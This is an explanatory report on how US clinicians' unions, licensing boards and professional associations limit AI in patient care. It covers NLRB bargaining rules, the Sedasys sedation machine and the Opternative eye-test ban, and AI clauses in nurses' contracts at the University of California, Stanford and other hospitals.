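# How clinicians' unions, licensing boards and professional associations limit and shape the use of AI in care

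## Who speaks for clinicians, and what powers they have over AI

In the United States, the hospital, clinic or insurer that pays for artificial intelligence (AI) usually decides whether to use it in patient care. Nurses, doctors and therapists can object, or set terms, through three kinds of organization. Labor unions bargain with employers over pay and working conditions. State licensing boards decide who may practice medicine, nursing, psychology and the other health professions. Professional associations, such as the American Medical Association and the American Psychological Association, write ethics codes and lobby legislators. A hospital nurse may deal with all three, since she holds a license from her state's board of nursing, may pay dues to an association, and works under a union contract if her coworkers have voted for a union.

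### Where each body gets its power

A union's power comes from the employer's need for its members' labor and from federal law, which requires the employer to bargain with the union. That power covers only the bargaining unit, the group of employees the union represents. The union and the employer put their terms in a binding contract called a collective bargaining agreement, and some of these contracts now have an AI clause, which governs how the employer may introduce or use AI. If the employer breaks the clause, the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint that can go to an arbitrator. Its members can also strike. Unions don't have these powers over a telehealth company whose staff never organized or an app that a patient downloads at home.

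State legislatures define each profession's scope of practice (the tasks its license holders may perform) and forbid unauthorized practice (performing those tasks without a license). Licensing boards, often made up largely of members of the profession, apply these laws by granting licenses and disciplining the people who hold them. A board has authority over every practitioner in the state, unionized or not, but it cannot tell a hospital how many nurses to employ. It can discipline a doctor who signs whatever AI software produces, and it can act, or ask prosecutors to act, against a company whose software does work that the law reserves to license holders.

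A licensing board that orders a business to stop selling a product or service risks antitrust liability. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, sent letters telling non-dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. The same rule would apply to a medical board that ordered a software company out of the market on its own authority.

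Professional associations have no comparable power to compel. Membership is voluntary, and the harshest penalty for breaking an association's code is expulsion. The code gains legal force only where a legislature, board or court adopts it. Associations have more influence through lobbying, because they can ask legislatures for laws that boards will later enforce.

Some groups with "association" in their names are also unions. The New York State Nurses Association and the Washington State Nurses Association, for example, negotiate contracts as well as speak for the profession. The federal government's count of union members includes people in any employee association that works like a union.

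### What labor law lets a union do about software

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, enforced by the federal National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), governs most private employers. It does not cover supervisors, independent contractors or government employees; other laws apply to them. If a private hospital with a nurses' union wants software to take over part of the nurses' work, what can the union make the hospital do?

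Much depends on whether the hospital must bargain over the purchase. The act requires bargaining over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner Corp.* (1958), the Supreme Court divided possible topics into mandatory subjects, which fall under that phrase, and permissive ones, which do not. Clean Slate for Worker Power's *Mandatory Subjects of Bargaining* (2022) points out that this division is not in the text of the act. An employer breaks the law if it refuses to discuss a mandatory subject. Either side may make proposals on a permissive subject, but neither may hold out for them to the point of impasse. Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining* notes that good faith is no defense for doing so.

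Two later cases bear on whether a hospital must bargain before buying AI. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer had replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, and the Court held that it should have bargained first. A concurring opinion, quoted in Kirkland & Ellis' *Operational Changes*, distinguished such subcontracting from "larger entrepreneurial questions" such as what to produce and how to invest capital in fixed assets. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court found no duty to bargain over a decision to close part of a business. Buying triage software resembles both kinds of decision. It is a capital investment, which favors the hospital, but it also moves work away from the bargaining unit while the work itself goes on much as before, as in *Fibreboard*. The NLRB acknowledges in its guide for employers, *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*,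 that telling the two kinds of decision apart may be a difficult legal question.

Even where the hospital wins that argument, it has to bargain over the effects of its decision on the nurses, such as layoffs, transfers, retraining and severance pay. The union also has a right, with some exceptions, to information that is relevant to and reasonably necessary for its work as the nurses' representative. This may be its most useful right when a hospital introduces new software, because the union can't bargain over much without knowing which tasks the software will take over or how many nurses management expects to need afterward.

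The duty to bargain does not give unions a veto, because the act compels neither side to agree or make concessions. If talks fail after enough good-faith effort, the employer may declare an impasse and put its last offer into effect, according to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*. If the union disputes that the talks reached an impasse, the agency decides based on the history of the negotiations. A hospital that bargains patiently can therefore still introduce the software, though later and perhaps on terms it would not have offered at the start.

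All this assumes that the union and the employer are negotiating. Hospitals often introduce software in the middle of a contract that doesn't mention it, then cite the management-rights clause, which reserves certain decisions to the employer. The NLRB has twice changed its test for how much such a clause permits in recent years. In *MV Transportation* (2019), it considered only whether the contract's language covered the change. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (December 2024), it returned to an older, stricter test, under which the employer may skip bargaining only if the union has clearly and unmistakably waived its right to bargain over the change. In its announcement, *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard*, the NLRB said the 2019 test had made it easier for employers to avoid bargaining.

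In *Endurance*, a waste-hauling company put cameras in its trucks to monitor drivers, relying on a contract clause that let it "implement changes in equipment", according to Mondaq's *NLRB Returns to More Onerous Standard for Employers' Unilateral Changes*. Many hospital contracts give management control over technology and equipment in similarly broad terms. Under the 2019 test, those terms could well cover software that ranks patients by urgency, but under the 2024 test the hospital would need a far more specific clause.

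The stricter test may not last. Crystal Carey, the NLRB's general counsel and chief prosecutor, wrote in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she had told an administrative law judge in a brief that the *Endurance* standard should be overturned, and that she intended to urge the Board to return to the 2019 rule. The Board has a 3–1 Republican majority, but the law firm Jackson Lewis reminds employers that existing precedent controls until the Board changes it. The new majority's first reversal, in late September 2026, was on a different question, how far the law protects workers who lose their temper on picket lines and in similar settings, as Law360 reported in *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. While the test is unsettled, unions have reason to want a clause that names AI, because it would leave much less to be decided under a general reservation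 of rights.

A dispute over such a clause normally goes to arbitration. The union files a grievance, and if the two sides can't settle it, an arbitrator they have both accepted interprets the contract and issues a ruling that courts rarely overturn. An unfair labor practice is a breach of the act, and the NLRB handles it. The same event can be both a contract dispute and an unfair labor practice. After *Endurance*, Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Returns to Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Test* (2024) advised employers to consider taking disputes over unilateral changes to arbitration, because the Board might be less favorable to employers.

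The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* describes two kinds of lawful strikers. Economic strikers want better pay or conditions, and their employer may not fire them but may hire permanent replacements. An employer can neither fire nor permanently replace workers who strike to protest an unfair labor practice, and it must take them back when the strike ends, even if it has to dismiss the people it hired in their place. Strikers take a risk because the agency often has to decide afterward which kind of strike it was. A union that believes management has brought in software without bargaining therefore has good reason to file a charge first and to strike over that charge. Most union contracts also ban strikes while they are in force, and an employer may discipline or fire workers who break the ban, unless they are protesting certain kinds of unfair labor practice.

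A union must also give a health care institution at least ten days' notice before a strike, and workers who walk out sooner lose the act's protection. Congress meant the delay to protect patients, but it also gives the employer time to hire substitutes. In *NLRB v. Alaris Health at Castle Hill*, a federal appeals case about a nursing-home chain, the union gave notice in September 2014 of a three-day strike. A company witness testified that staffing agencies would supply replacements only for a minimum of four to six weeks, although she did not identify who had negotiated those terms. Under such terms, a short strike can cost the strikers more than a few days' wages and leave the employer paying for weeks of temporary staff.

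### How many clinicians have a union

These rights are theoretical for most American clinicians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 12.0 percent of healthcare practitioners and technical workers were union members in 2025, the same as in 2024, compared with 10.0 percent of all employees. The latest figures for single occupations are for 2024 and come from Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment by Occupation*, which uses the same household survey. Coverage is a little higher than membership because union contracts also protect coworkers who have not joined.

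| Occupation, 2024 | Union members | Covered by a union contract |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 17.7% | 19.7% |
| Healthcare social workers | 14.2% | 17.2% |
| Mental health counselors | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| Physicians other than surgeons | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Physician assistants | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Nurse practitioners | 5.1% | 7.6% |

The figure for nurses is reliable because the sample included more than 3,000 of them. The figures for therapists are rough. The survey reached 121 mental health counselors, which leaves a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way. It reached only 20 marriage and family therapists and six clinical or counseling psychologists, too few for a useful estimate. It also leaves out self-employed workers, including therapists with their own practices, though they have no employer to bargain with.

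Estimates vary with the method, but they suggest that union membership among doctors is rising. The American Medical Association's *Scenarios on Collective Action and Physician Unions* (2024) counted 46,689 union members in 2014, or 5.7 percent of practicing physicians, and 67,673 in 2019, or 7.2 percent. The Denver Gazette gives an estimate of 8 percent for 2024. Doctors in training account for part of the growth. Their main union, the Committee of Interns and Residents, reported more than 40,000 members by September 2025. Fully trained doctors have begun to organize too. A study by Hayden Rooke-Ley and colleagues at Brown University, summarized in HealthDay's *2000 to 2024 Saw Rise in Physician Union Petitions*, found 44 petitions to form unions that included such doctors in the 23 years to 2022, and 33 more between January 2023 and May 2024.

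Workers at government hospitals, where the National Labor Relations Act does not apply, can lose their union contracts quickly. In August 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs said it was terminating the contracts covering most of its unionized employees, including at least 16,000 nurses, according to the Washington State Nurses Association's *Union support remains strong despite Trump administration's anti-union actions*.

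Nurses and doctors all hold licenses, but about four in five nurses and more than nine in ten doctors work without a union contract. They don't have whatever protection an AI clause gives unless their employers copy what unionized hospitals have agreed to.

### One phone call, done four ways

Arguments about AI in care are often about whether software replaces clinicians or helps them. Here, substitution means that AI or other software does a task a clinician used to do, so the task needs fewer clinician hours. Assistance means that AI helps a clinician who still does the task and is responsible for the result.

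When a patient asks a health plan for mental health care, someone must first determine how urgent the need is and what kind of care would meet it, a process called triage. Therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a health system and insurer, went on strike in Northern California in March 2026, partly over changes to triage. NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* reports, citing one of the clinicians, that the first call used to be a 10-to-15-minute screening by a licensed clinician. In such a screening, the clinician can notice a hesitation and ask an unscripted question before deciding what the patient needs. A clinician who misses a suicidal caller may have to answer to her licensing board.

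Software that pulls up the caller's history, takes notes and suggests a level of urgency assists the clinician, because she still decides. But if it cuts a 15-minute call to ten, the same number of calls needs a third fewer clinician hours, and management can use the time saved for longer conversations or for a smaller team. Another risk is that a clinician with a long queue comes to approve the suggestions by habit, so that the software is doing the task under her name.

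In another arrangement, a clerk without a clinical license reads questions from a script and follows its instructions on where to send the caller. Kaiser's therapists described this change, which requires no AI. The judgment is now made by whoever wrote the script, who had to foresee every important answer, rather than by the person on the phone. For a union, this is the familiar problem of lower-paid workers taking over its members' work, which is close to the issue in *Fibreboard*. For a licensing board, the issue is whether the clerk is collecting information or making a clinical assessment that the law reserves to license holders.

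Software can also fully replace the person who screens patients, using an online form or a chatbot to question them and assign the next step. A clerk's script is much easier to automate than a licensed clinician's screening, because a person can follow the script without using judgment. Clinicians who object to scripts may therefore be objecting to AI as well, even in a workplace that has not yet installed any.

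In 2026 most AI in mental health care still only assisted therapists. They used it to transcribe and summarize sessions, update records and bill insurers, and nearly 40 products offered transcription or other documentation help, according to the NPR report. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said that spring that she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in the field. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, saw little clinical use and called the tools "not well tested". Among the exceptions was the British company Limbic, which sells patient intake software and a chatbot that coaches patients in cognitive behavioral therapy techniques at any hour. Its founder said that it was serving patients in 13 US states. Elsewhere in medicine, software flags suspected strokes on scans and warns of hospital patients who may be getting worse, and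 clinicians check the alerts. In Utah, AI has begun to renew some prescriptions.

### Two accounts of why professions set limits

Economists have long disagreed about why professions restrict who may do their work. One explanation is that the restrictions protect patients, who cannot easily judge the care they receive. Its classic statement is Kenneth Arrow's "Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care" (1963). A person buying bread can judge the loaf and go to another baker tomorrow. A sick person cannot try a treatment before needing it, often cannot tell afterward whether it worked or she would have recovered anyway, and knows far less than the person selling it. Competition therefore disciplines sellers poorly. Arrow argued that other institutions develop to compensate, including licensing, professional training, and the expectation that doctors will put patients' welfare ahead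 of profit. He acknowledged that licensing also restricts supply and raises costs. Arrow's reasoning about patients applies fairly well to software. A caller who cannot judge a therapist's assessment can hardly judge an algorithm's, and an employer that saves money by using the algorithm may not be a reliable judge for her. Clinicians who see the cases that go wrong, and must answer for them, are in a better position to set limits.

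The self-interest account looks first at who gains from regulation. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman observed that the pressure to license an occupation usually comes from its members and rarely from its customers. Each member has a lot at stake, while the harm to the public is spread across so many people that they have little reason to organize. He described the American Medical Association as in effect a trade union that held down the number of doctors, and he argued that licensing hindered experiments with new ways of delivering care. He preferred certification, under which the state vouches for qualified practitioners but leaves patients free to choose someone else. George Stigler generalized the point in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing that an industry seeks out regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He listed control over the entry of rivals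 and over substitute products among the favors an industry wants from the state, and gave the example of butter producers who would like to suppress margarine. The account can hold even when everyone involved is sincere. A therapist may honestly believe that only people like her can conduct a screening call safely, and a law to that effect would still shut out a cheaper competitor and leave some callers waiting longer or paying more.

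## Two earlier disputes: automated sedation and online eye tests

The public-protection and self-interest accounts both fit two disputes that began before generative AI. In one, anesthesiologists opposed a machine that sedated patients for colonoscopies. In the other, optometrists opposed an online test that let people renew a glasses prescription from home. The two groups' professional associations took their case to a federal regulator and a state legislature.

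### Sedasys

Before Sedasys, an American having a colonoscopy usually got one of two kinds of sedation. A nurse could give midazolam and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, which left some patients groggy for the rest of the day. Or an anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist could give propofol, which takes effect quickly and wears off within minutes. Propofol is riskier, because a patient who gets too much may stop breathing and the drug has no antidote. A warning on its label therefore reserved it for people trained in general anesthesia who were not also carrying out the procedure.

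Gastroenterologists who followed the warning had to bring in a second specialist. Their association, the American College of Gastroenterology, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, to remove the warning. The American Society of Anesthesiologists testified against the petition in 2005, and the FDA denied it in August 2010. According to the society's *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010), the agency concluded that the drug's risks justified the added cost of an anesthesiologist.

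Johnson & Johnson had been working since 2000 on a machine that would let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol themselves. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how it worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine used that rate and the patient's weight to calculate a first dose, which it delivered over three minutes. It then kept the drug flowing at the chosen rate. The clinician could raise the rate at most once every three minutes, and could press a button for a small extra dose at most once every 90 seconds.

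Meanwhile the machine tracked the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It tested whether the patient was responsive by sounding a prompt and vibrating a handset that the patient had to squeeze. If blood oxygen began to fall, Sedasys sounded an alarm, paused the propofol and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, it cut off the drug until a clinician restarted it. It also increased the flow of oxygen automatically.

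The company tested Sedasys in 2007 on 1,000 patients at eight sites, assigning them at random to the machine or to the usual midazolam and opioid. Sedasys did much better in colonoscopies on the company's main measure, which combined how often, how far and for how long blood oxygen fell. About 5 percent of its colonoscopy patients had a significant drop in oxygen, compared with 15 percent of those given the usual drugs. Its colonoscopy patients also recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes, compared with 6.3 for the others. In upper endoscopies, where the doctor examines the throat and stomach, the difference in oxygen levels was too small to rule out chance.

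The trial also gave critics their best evidence. Twelve of the 496 Sedasys patients (2.4 percent) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five of the 504 in the other group (1.0 percent). Five of the Sedasys patients slipped briefly into general anesthesia, as did one patient in the other group. Johnson & Johnson replied that none of the five Sedasys patients had stopped breathing or lost oxygen.

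The anesthesiologists' society raised similar concerns with the FDA's advisory panel. It argued that the company had too little safety data, that the machine's oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements had limits, and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's ASC Review. The panel still voted 8–2 in May 2009 to recommend approval with conditions, but the FDA's device center told the company in February 2010 that it could not approve the machine and formally denied approval that October. The society publicly supported the decision.

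Much of the argument between the company and the agency was about what to compare Sedasys with. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of a hearing on the company's appeal, sets out both positions. Johnson & Johnson wanted to compare the machine with midazolam and an opioid, the care it expected to replace. The device center wanted a comparison with propofol given by someone with anesthesia training, because the company proposed to do without that safeguard. Both comparisons were reasonable. The trial showed that Sedasys kept colonoscopy patients' oxygen levels steadier than ordinary sedation did, but it did not establish whether the machine was as safe as an anesthesiologist.

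The two sides settled the appeal before the hearing, and the FDA approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013. Hospitals could use it only for light or moderate sedation during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies in adults who were healthy or had mild illness. One trained team member had to manage the sedation and take no part in the procedure. An anesthesia professional also had to be on site in case of emergency.

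The FDA was willing to drop the on-site requirement if new evidence supported it. It ordered two studies of ordinary use, one with 866 patients and one with 7,430. The requirement would stay if the first study had a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm, or if the second had two or more rescues by anesthesia professionals.

Once approval looked likely, the anesthesiologists' society stopped trying to block the machine and pushed for restrictive guidelines, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). The society set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions and planned talks with Johnson & Johnson about supervision and training, as Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* reported. It later issued its own guidance on how hospitals should use such machines.

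### Why Sedasys failed

Only four American hospitals were using Sedasys in May 2015. In March 2016, less than three years after the machine was approved, Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling it. In a statement quoted in Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, the company spoke of putting money into "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities".

Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per procedure, while an anesthesia provider charged $600 to $2,000. *The Sinking of Sedasys*, an article on the website of AORN, the association of operating-room nurses, explains why hospitals and clinics often saw none of the savings. Insurers typically paid the hospital or clinic one fixed sum for a colonoscopy, including drugs and equipment, and paid the anesthesia provider a separate fee. A clinic that switched to Sedasys therefore saved the insurer the separate fee but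 had to cover the machine's supplies out of its own fixed payment, and it might also have to spend up to $200,000 on the machine.

A hospital could recover some of that money by treating more patients. At ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, colonoscopy patients were ready to leave after 15 minutes. An administrator thought each procedure room could add two or three colonoscopies to its usual 15 a day, and he was considering cutting a nursing shift in the recovery room. The gastroenterologist there had usually sedated patients himself because the hospital was short of anesthesiologists. At this hospital, the machine therefore threatened recovery nurses' hours more directly than anesthesiologists' jobs.

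Hospitals' experience with Sedasys varied. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) described its use on 2,677 patients at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle. Doctors completed colonoscopies and found polyps about as often as they had with the older drugs, and procedures and recovery took less time. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California found that the machine took longer to set up and added to the cost of each case. It eventually used the machine only for patients who were hard to sedate by other means.

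Some of the complaints were about the design. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, argued that the machine failed partly because it could lower the dose by itself but not raise it. They also thought it dosed too slowly for the rapid turnover of upper endoscopies, and said that neither patients nor doctors were satisfied with moderate sedation. Satisfaction scores were high in the company's trial, but that trial compared the machine with midazolam. Doctors and patients who were used to propofol from an anesthesiologist, which often means deeper sedation, had reason to expect more.

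The restrictions did further damage because many colonoscopy patients were not healthy enough to qualify, and a clinic that had hoped to manage without an anesthesia provider still needed one in the building. Some facilities may also have feared lawsuits. Most of the people who stressed these problems in the AORN article worked in anesthesia, so their views deserve some caution. But Andrew Ross, who led gastroenterology at Virginia Mason and wanted to keep the machine, said the company had told his hospital that the decision was "driven purely by economics".

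Anesthesiologists' resistance probably mattered less than the way insurers paid for sedation. Hospitals would have lost the same amount on each case even if the society had never objected. The resistance may have delayed approval and contributed to the restrictions, but the company's own trial results gave the FDA grounds for both. Safety problems after approval don't seem to explain the withdrawal either. The company denied that they played a part, and a serious recall in 2015 was over disinfectants that damaged the control unit's plastic.

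### Opternative and South Carolina

The second dispute was over a much simpler product, an online test of refractive error, the focusing fault that glasses and contact lenses correct. Opternative, a Chicago company that renamed itself Visibly in 2018, offered the test. According to the South Carolina Supreme Court in *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners* (2026), users had to be between 18 and 55 and to have had a lens prescription before. They filled in a medical history, stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions by voice or phone, much as they would in front of an eye chart.

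The test was free. For $35, users could send the results to an optometrist or ophthalmologist licensed in their state, who decided whether to write a prescription, usually within 24 hours. The software did the measuring, but a clinician was still responsible for the result. The company also had a financial interest in selling contact lenses, since it worked with online lens retailers and owned one.

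The test could not show whether the eye was healthy. An optometrist examining a patient in person can find glaucoma, cataracts, retinal damage, and signs of diabetes or high blood pressure. They can also check whether a contact lens is irritating the cornea, which can lead to scarring and vision loss before the patient notices anything wrong. Opternative told users that its test did not replace a comprehensive exam and advised them to have one every year.

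Optometrists replied that people would skip the exam anyway, or think they had already had one. The South Carolina Optometric Physicians Association lobbied for a state law against prescriptions based on such tests. The South Carolina Medical Association and the American Optometric Association supported the effort. The American Optometric Association presented the bill as a defense of patient care and the doctor-patient relationship. It has also campaigned against what it called "anti-patient legislation" from 1-800 Contacts, an online retailer that competes with optometrists for lens sales.

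The legislature passed the Eye Care Consumer Protection Law in May 2016. It bars eye doctors from basing a prescription solely on refractive error and bans prescriptions generated by a "kiosk", which it defines broadly enough to include a phone app. The law also requires prescriptions for glasses and contact lenses to expire within a year, which sends patients back to an eye doctor more often. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill, writing that it used health rules "to stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". Lawmakers overrode the veto 98 to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate.

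The law barred doctors from relying on the test alone, though the company could still put it online. Opternative left South Carolina because eye doctors there would no longer use the test. Doctors could combine it with an in-person exam, but that would remove most of the convenience.

Opternative sued the state's medical board and licensing department in October 2016, represented by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against economic regulation. The state optometrists' association joined the case as a defendant. The courts spent the first years deciding whether the company had the right to sue. A trial judge ruled that it did not, an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2021, and the state's Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in 2022. The case then went back to the trial court, which upheld the law in June 2024. The American Optometric Association (2024) welcomed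 the decision, saying it held remote vision tests to the same standard of care as eye doctors.

The state Supreme Court also upheld the law, unanimously, on January 21, 2026. Both sides agreed that the court should apply rational basis review, a lenient test under which a law stands if it bears a reasonable relationship to a legitimate government interest. A challenger has to disprove every conceivable justification for the law. Opternative pointed out that the American Academy of Ophthalmology, the association of eye physicians and surgeons, did not consider an in-person exam necessary before every lens prescription. It also noted that South Carolina had passed a law within weeks of the ban allowing many other kinds of telemedicine. The court answered that the legislature could deal with one risk at a time, and that doctors in most other telemedicine could at least see the patient's condition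 in a photograph or on video.

The court relied on sworn statements from an optometrist and a neuro-ophthalmologist about the diseases that an in-person exam can reveal. It acknowledged that these statements also contained support for the other side. It cited no evidence on whether people who renewed a prescription online had fewer eye exams as a result. The public-health case for the ban depends heavily on whether they did, but rational basis review did not require the state to prove it. The company's lawyer told News From The States that the court had approved a law "tailor made to destroy one company".

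The court wrote that the test was "FDA approved" and available in 35 states by the time of the ruling. But the FDA regulates medical devices, while each state decides what a doctor must do before writing a prescription. A state can therefore keep its clinicians from relying on a device that the federal government allows companies to sell. The ban remains in force, although the court said it expected lawmakers to keep reviewing the policy as AI and other technology developed.

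### Safety and income on the same side

The FDA's conditions applied to every American hospital that bought Sedasys, and South Carolina's law covered every eye doctor in the state, although neither association had bargained with anyone. Going to the legislature also avoided the antitrust problem that North Carolina's dental board ran into, because a ban that lawmakers enact is the state's own act. Illinois later passed a law against AI therapy in the same way.

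In both disputes, concern for patients is hard to separate from concern for income. Too much propofol can kill, and the anesthesiologists who stressed this also earned fees for giving it. Eye exams find disease early, but they also bring customers into shops that sell glasses. The other side in each dispute had money at stake too, including the gastroenterologists who wanted to give propofol themselves and a test company that owned a lens retailer.

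Asking whether a restriction can be loosened when the evidence changes may be more useful than asking what motivated it. The FDA specified what Johnson & Johnson would have to show before hospitals could use Sedasys without an anesthesia professional on site. South Carolina set no such condition for online eye tests, so even strong evidence of their safety would not lift the ban unless the legislature acted.

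## What nurses' contracts say about AI

Since 2024, nurses at a number of American hospitals have negotiated contract clauses on AI. A nurses' union has to win these limits from one employer at a time, and they last only as long as the contract, whereas anesthesiologists and optometrists won limits that applied across a whole country or state. Some of the clauses contain terms a nurse can enforce, while others mostly state good intentions.

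### The University of California and Stanford

The University of California's contract with the California Nurses Association covers 25,000 nurses at 19 facilities. Members ratified it on November 22, 2025, according to National Nurses United's *UC registered nurses ratify contract*, and it runs until January 2, 2030. In the text posted by the University of California (2026), the article on new technology begins by stating that clinical technology, including AI, "is intended to complement, not diminish" nurses' skills and judgment. That statement of intent would be hard for an employer to breach, but two firmer sentences follow. Technology "shall not limit the Nurse's exercise of clinical judgment" in assessing patients and in planning and carrying out their care, and it "shall not be used to replace the Nurse's role in delivery of care".

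The second promise is weaker than it seems, because the same sentence includes an acknowledgment that new technology "may affect nursing duties". The university could probably let software take over some of a nurse's tasks as long as nurses still had a role in the patient's care. If ten nurses with software did the work of twelve without it, each of the ten would still have that role, so the union would struggle to show a breach.

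The article also entitles members of the professional practice committee, a committee of nurses, to take part in selecting, designing, building and validating any technology that affects nursing care. They can recommend changes, but the university decides whether to accept them. *Tentative Agreement Reached*, the California Nurses Association's summary for members, said nurses would "play a central role" in this work.

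In June 2025, the California Nurses Association's *CNA Notice of Intent to Negotiate a Successor Agreement* (2025) listed AI language, better training and a "Technology Despite Objection" provision among the union's demands. The provision's name recalls the "assignment despite objection" form, on which nurses record that they consider an assignment unsafe but will carry it out under protest. The final article mentions AI and training but has no "Technology Despite Objection" provision. The university brought its own language on new technology to the talks in September 2025, according to the University of California's *Negotiations Continue for Registered Nurses Contract*.

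Other parts of the contract make the wording of this article especially important. The university keeps the right to introduce "new or improved methods, programs, equipment, or facilities" without bargaining. The union can file a grievance over such a decision only if it violates an express written provision. While the contract is in force, the nurses may not strike, and neither side can demand bargaining over any other subject, even one neither had thought of when they signed. If the university in 2028 buys a kind of software that nobody foresaw in 2025, the union will have to rely largely on the technology article.

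In April 2025, nurses at Stanford Health Care and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital approved a three-year contract with an AI clause. Three-quarters of them voted for it, according to The Stanford Daily's *Nurses' union secures contract improvements with Stanford hospitals* (2025). Their union, the Committee for Recognition of Nursing Achievement, said that under the contract new technology "cannot supplant" nurses' clinical judgment (Local News Matters, 2025). The clause itself is softer, providing that technology "should not limit" a nurse's judgment and "is not intended to be used to eliminate the Nurse's role", as quoted in World Socialist Web Site's *CRONA nurses union pushes through sellout contract at Stanford Health* (2025).

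California's "shall" creates a duty, but an arbitrator could read Stanford's "should" as a recommendation. The words "not intended" concern the hospital's purpose, so a hospital that cut nursing jobs after installing software could say it had only meant to save nurses time. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leaders, concluded that the clause contains no enforceable protection. That conclusion is close to right about jobs but goes too far about clinical judgment. If a manager disciplined a nurse for departing from the software's advice, she could still cite the clause, and an arbitrator might give it weight.

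### Four contracts known mainly from summaries

Unions and news reports describe four other contracts but seldom quote their language. At South Shore University Hospital on Long Island, part of the Northwell system, nurses won the right in 2025 to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, called this a first for nurses' contracts in the state. Her account leaves unclear whether the hospital must wait for the nurses' approval or only show them the product first.

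The union at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, has described its contract in two ways, which shows how much depends on such details. Mission is one of 17 hospitals in six states where nurses ratified contracts with the hospital chain HCA Healthcare in October 2024. The union, National Nurses United, is the parent organization of the California and New York associations. It said at the time that the new language would ensure nurses "have a say" in how hospitals introduce technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports a stronger description from the union, that Mission would not use AI without union approval. That would amount to a veto, which unions otherwise lack. Without the contract's own wording, the first description is safer to rely on.

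Nurses at Munson in Traverse City, Michigan, reached a tentative agreement in June 2026. The Michigan Nurses Association said it included "guardrails around AI and technology", but the two sides withheld the details until members had voted, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026). The hospital had not yet bought AI note-taking or diagnostic software for its nurses. James Walker, a nurse on the bargaining committee, worried that software could copy a blood pressure reading into the record when the cuff was on wrong, and that a later decision would be based on that inaccurate reading.

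Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh followed on October 26, when they ratified a three-year contract less than a month after showing overwhelming support for a strike (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). Their union, SEIU Pennsylvania, represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners there (Joesbury, 2026, *Union sets Oct. 15 deadline for AGH contract talks agreement*). Staffing was a major issue in the talks, but the contract also has AI guardrails, which *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) called a first. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a promise of advance notice to a ban on layoffs.

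### Six kinds of obligation

What the union would have to prove in a grievance depends on what the clause requires the employer to do. Labor arbitrators commonly order the remedies below, though a contract can limit them.

| The employer must... | Breach | Who can prove it, and how | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice | It starts using software without telling the union, or tells it too late | The union, by comparing dates | An order to give notice and hold talks; sometimes an order to suspend the software |
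| Share information | It withholds what the clause lists, such as error rates or staffing plans | The union, from its request and the reply | An order to hand the information over |
| Consult a joint committee | It chooses software without involving the committee | The committee's nurses, from invitations and minutes | An order to consult, often after the purchase |
| Let nurses review a tool before use | It uses the tool on patients before the review is complete | The reviewing nurses, from the date of first use | An order to stop until they finish |
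| Honor a nurse's override | A manager or the software forces her to follow a recommendation, or she is punished for refusing | The nurse, from the chart, alert records and any written warning | Cancellation of the discipline, back pay, a change in practice |
| Avoid layoffs | It lays off nurses because of the software | The union, using staffing records that the hospital holds | Reinstatement and back pay |

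The University of California's article combines consultation with something close to an override clause. Stanford's is a weaker override clause, and South Shore's is a right to review. Kaiser Permanente's 2025 agreement with a group of unions, the subject of *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026), also relies on joint work between managers and staff.

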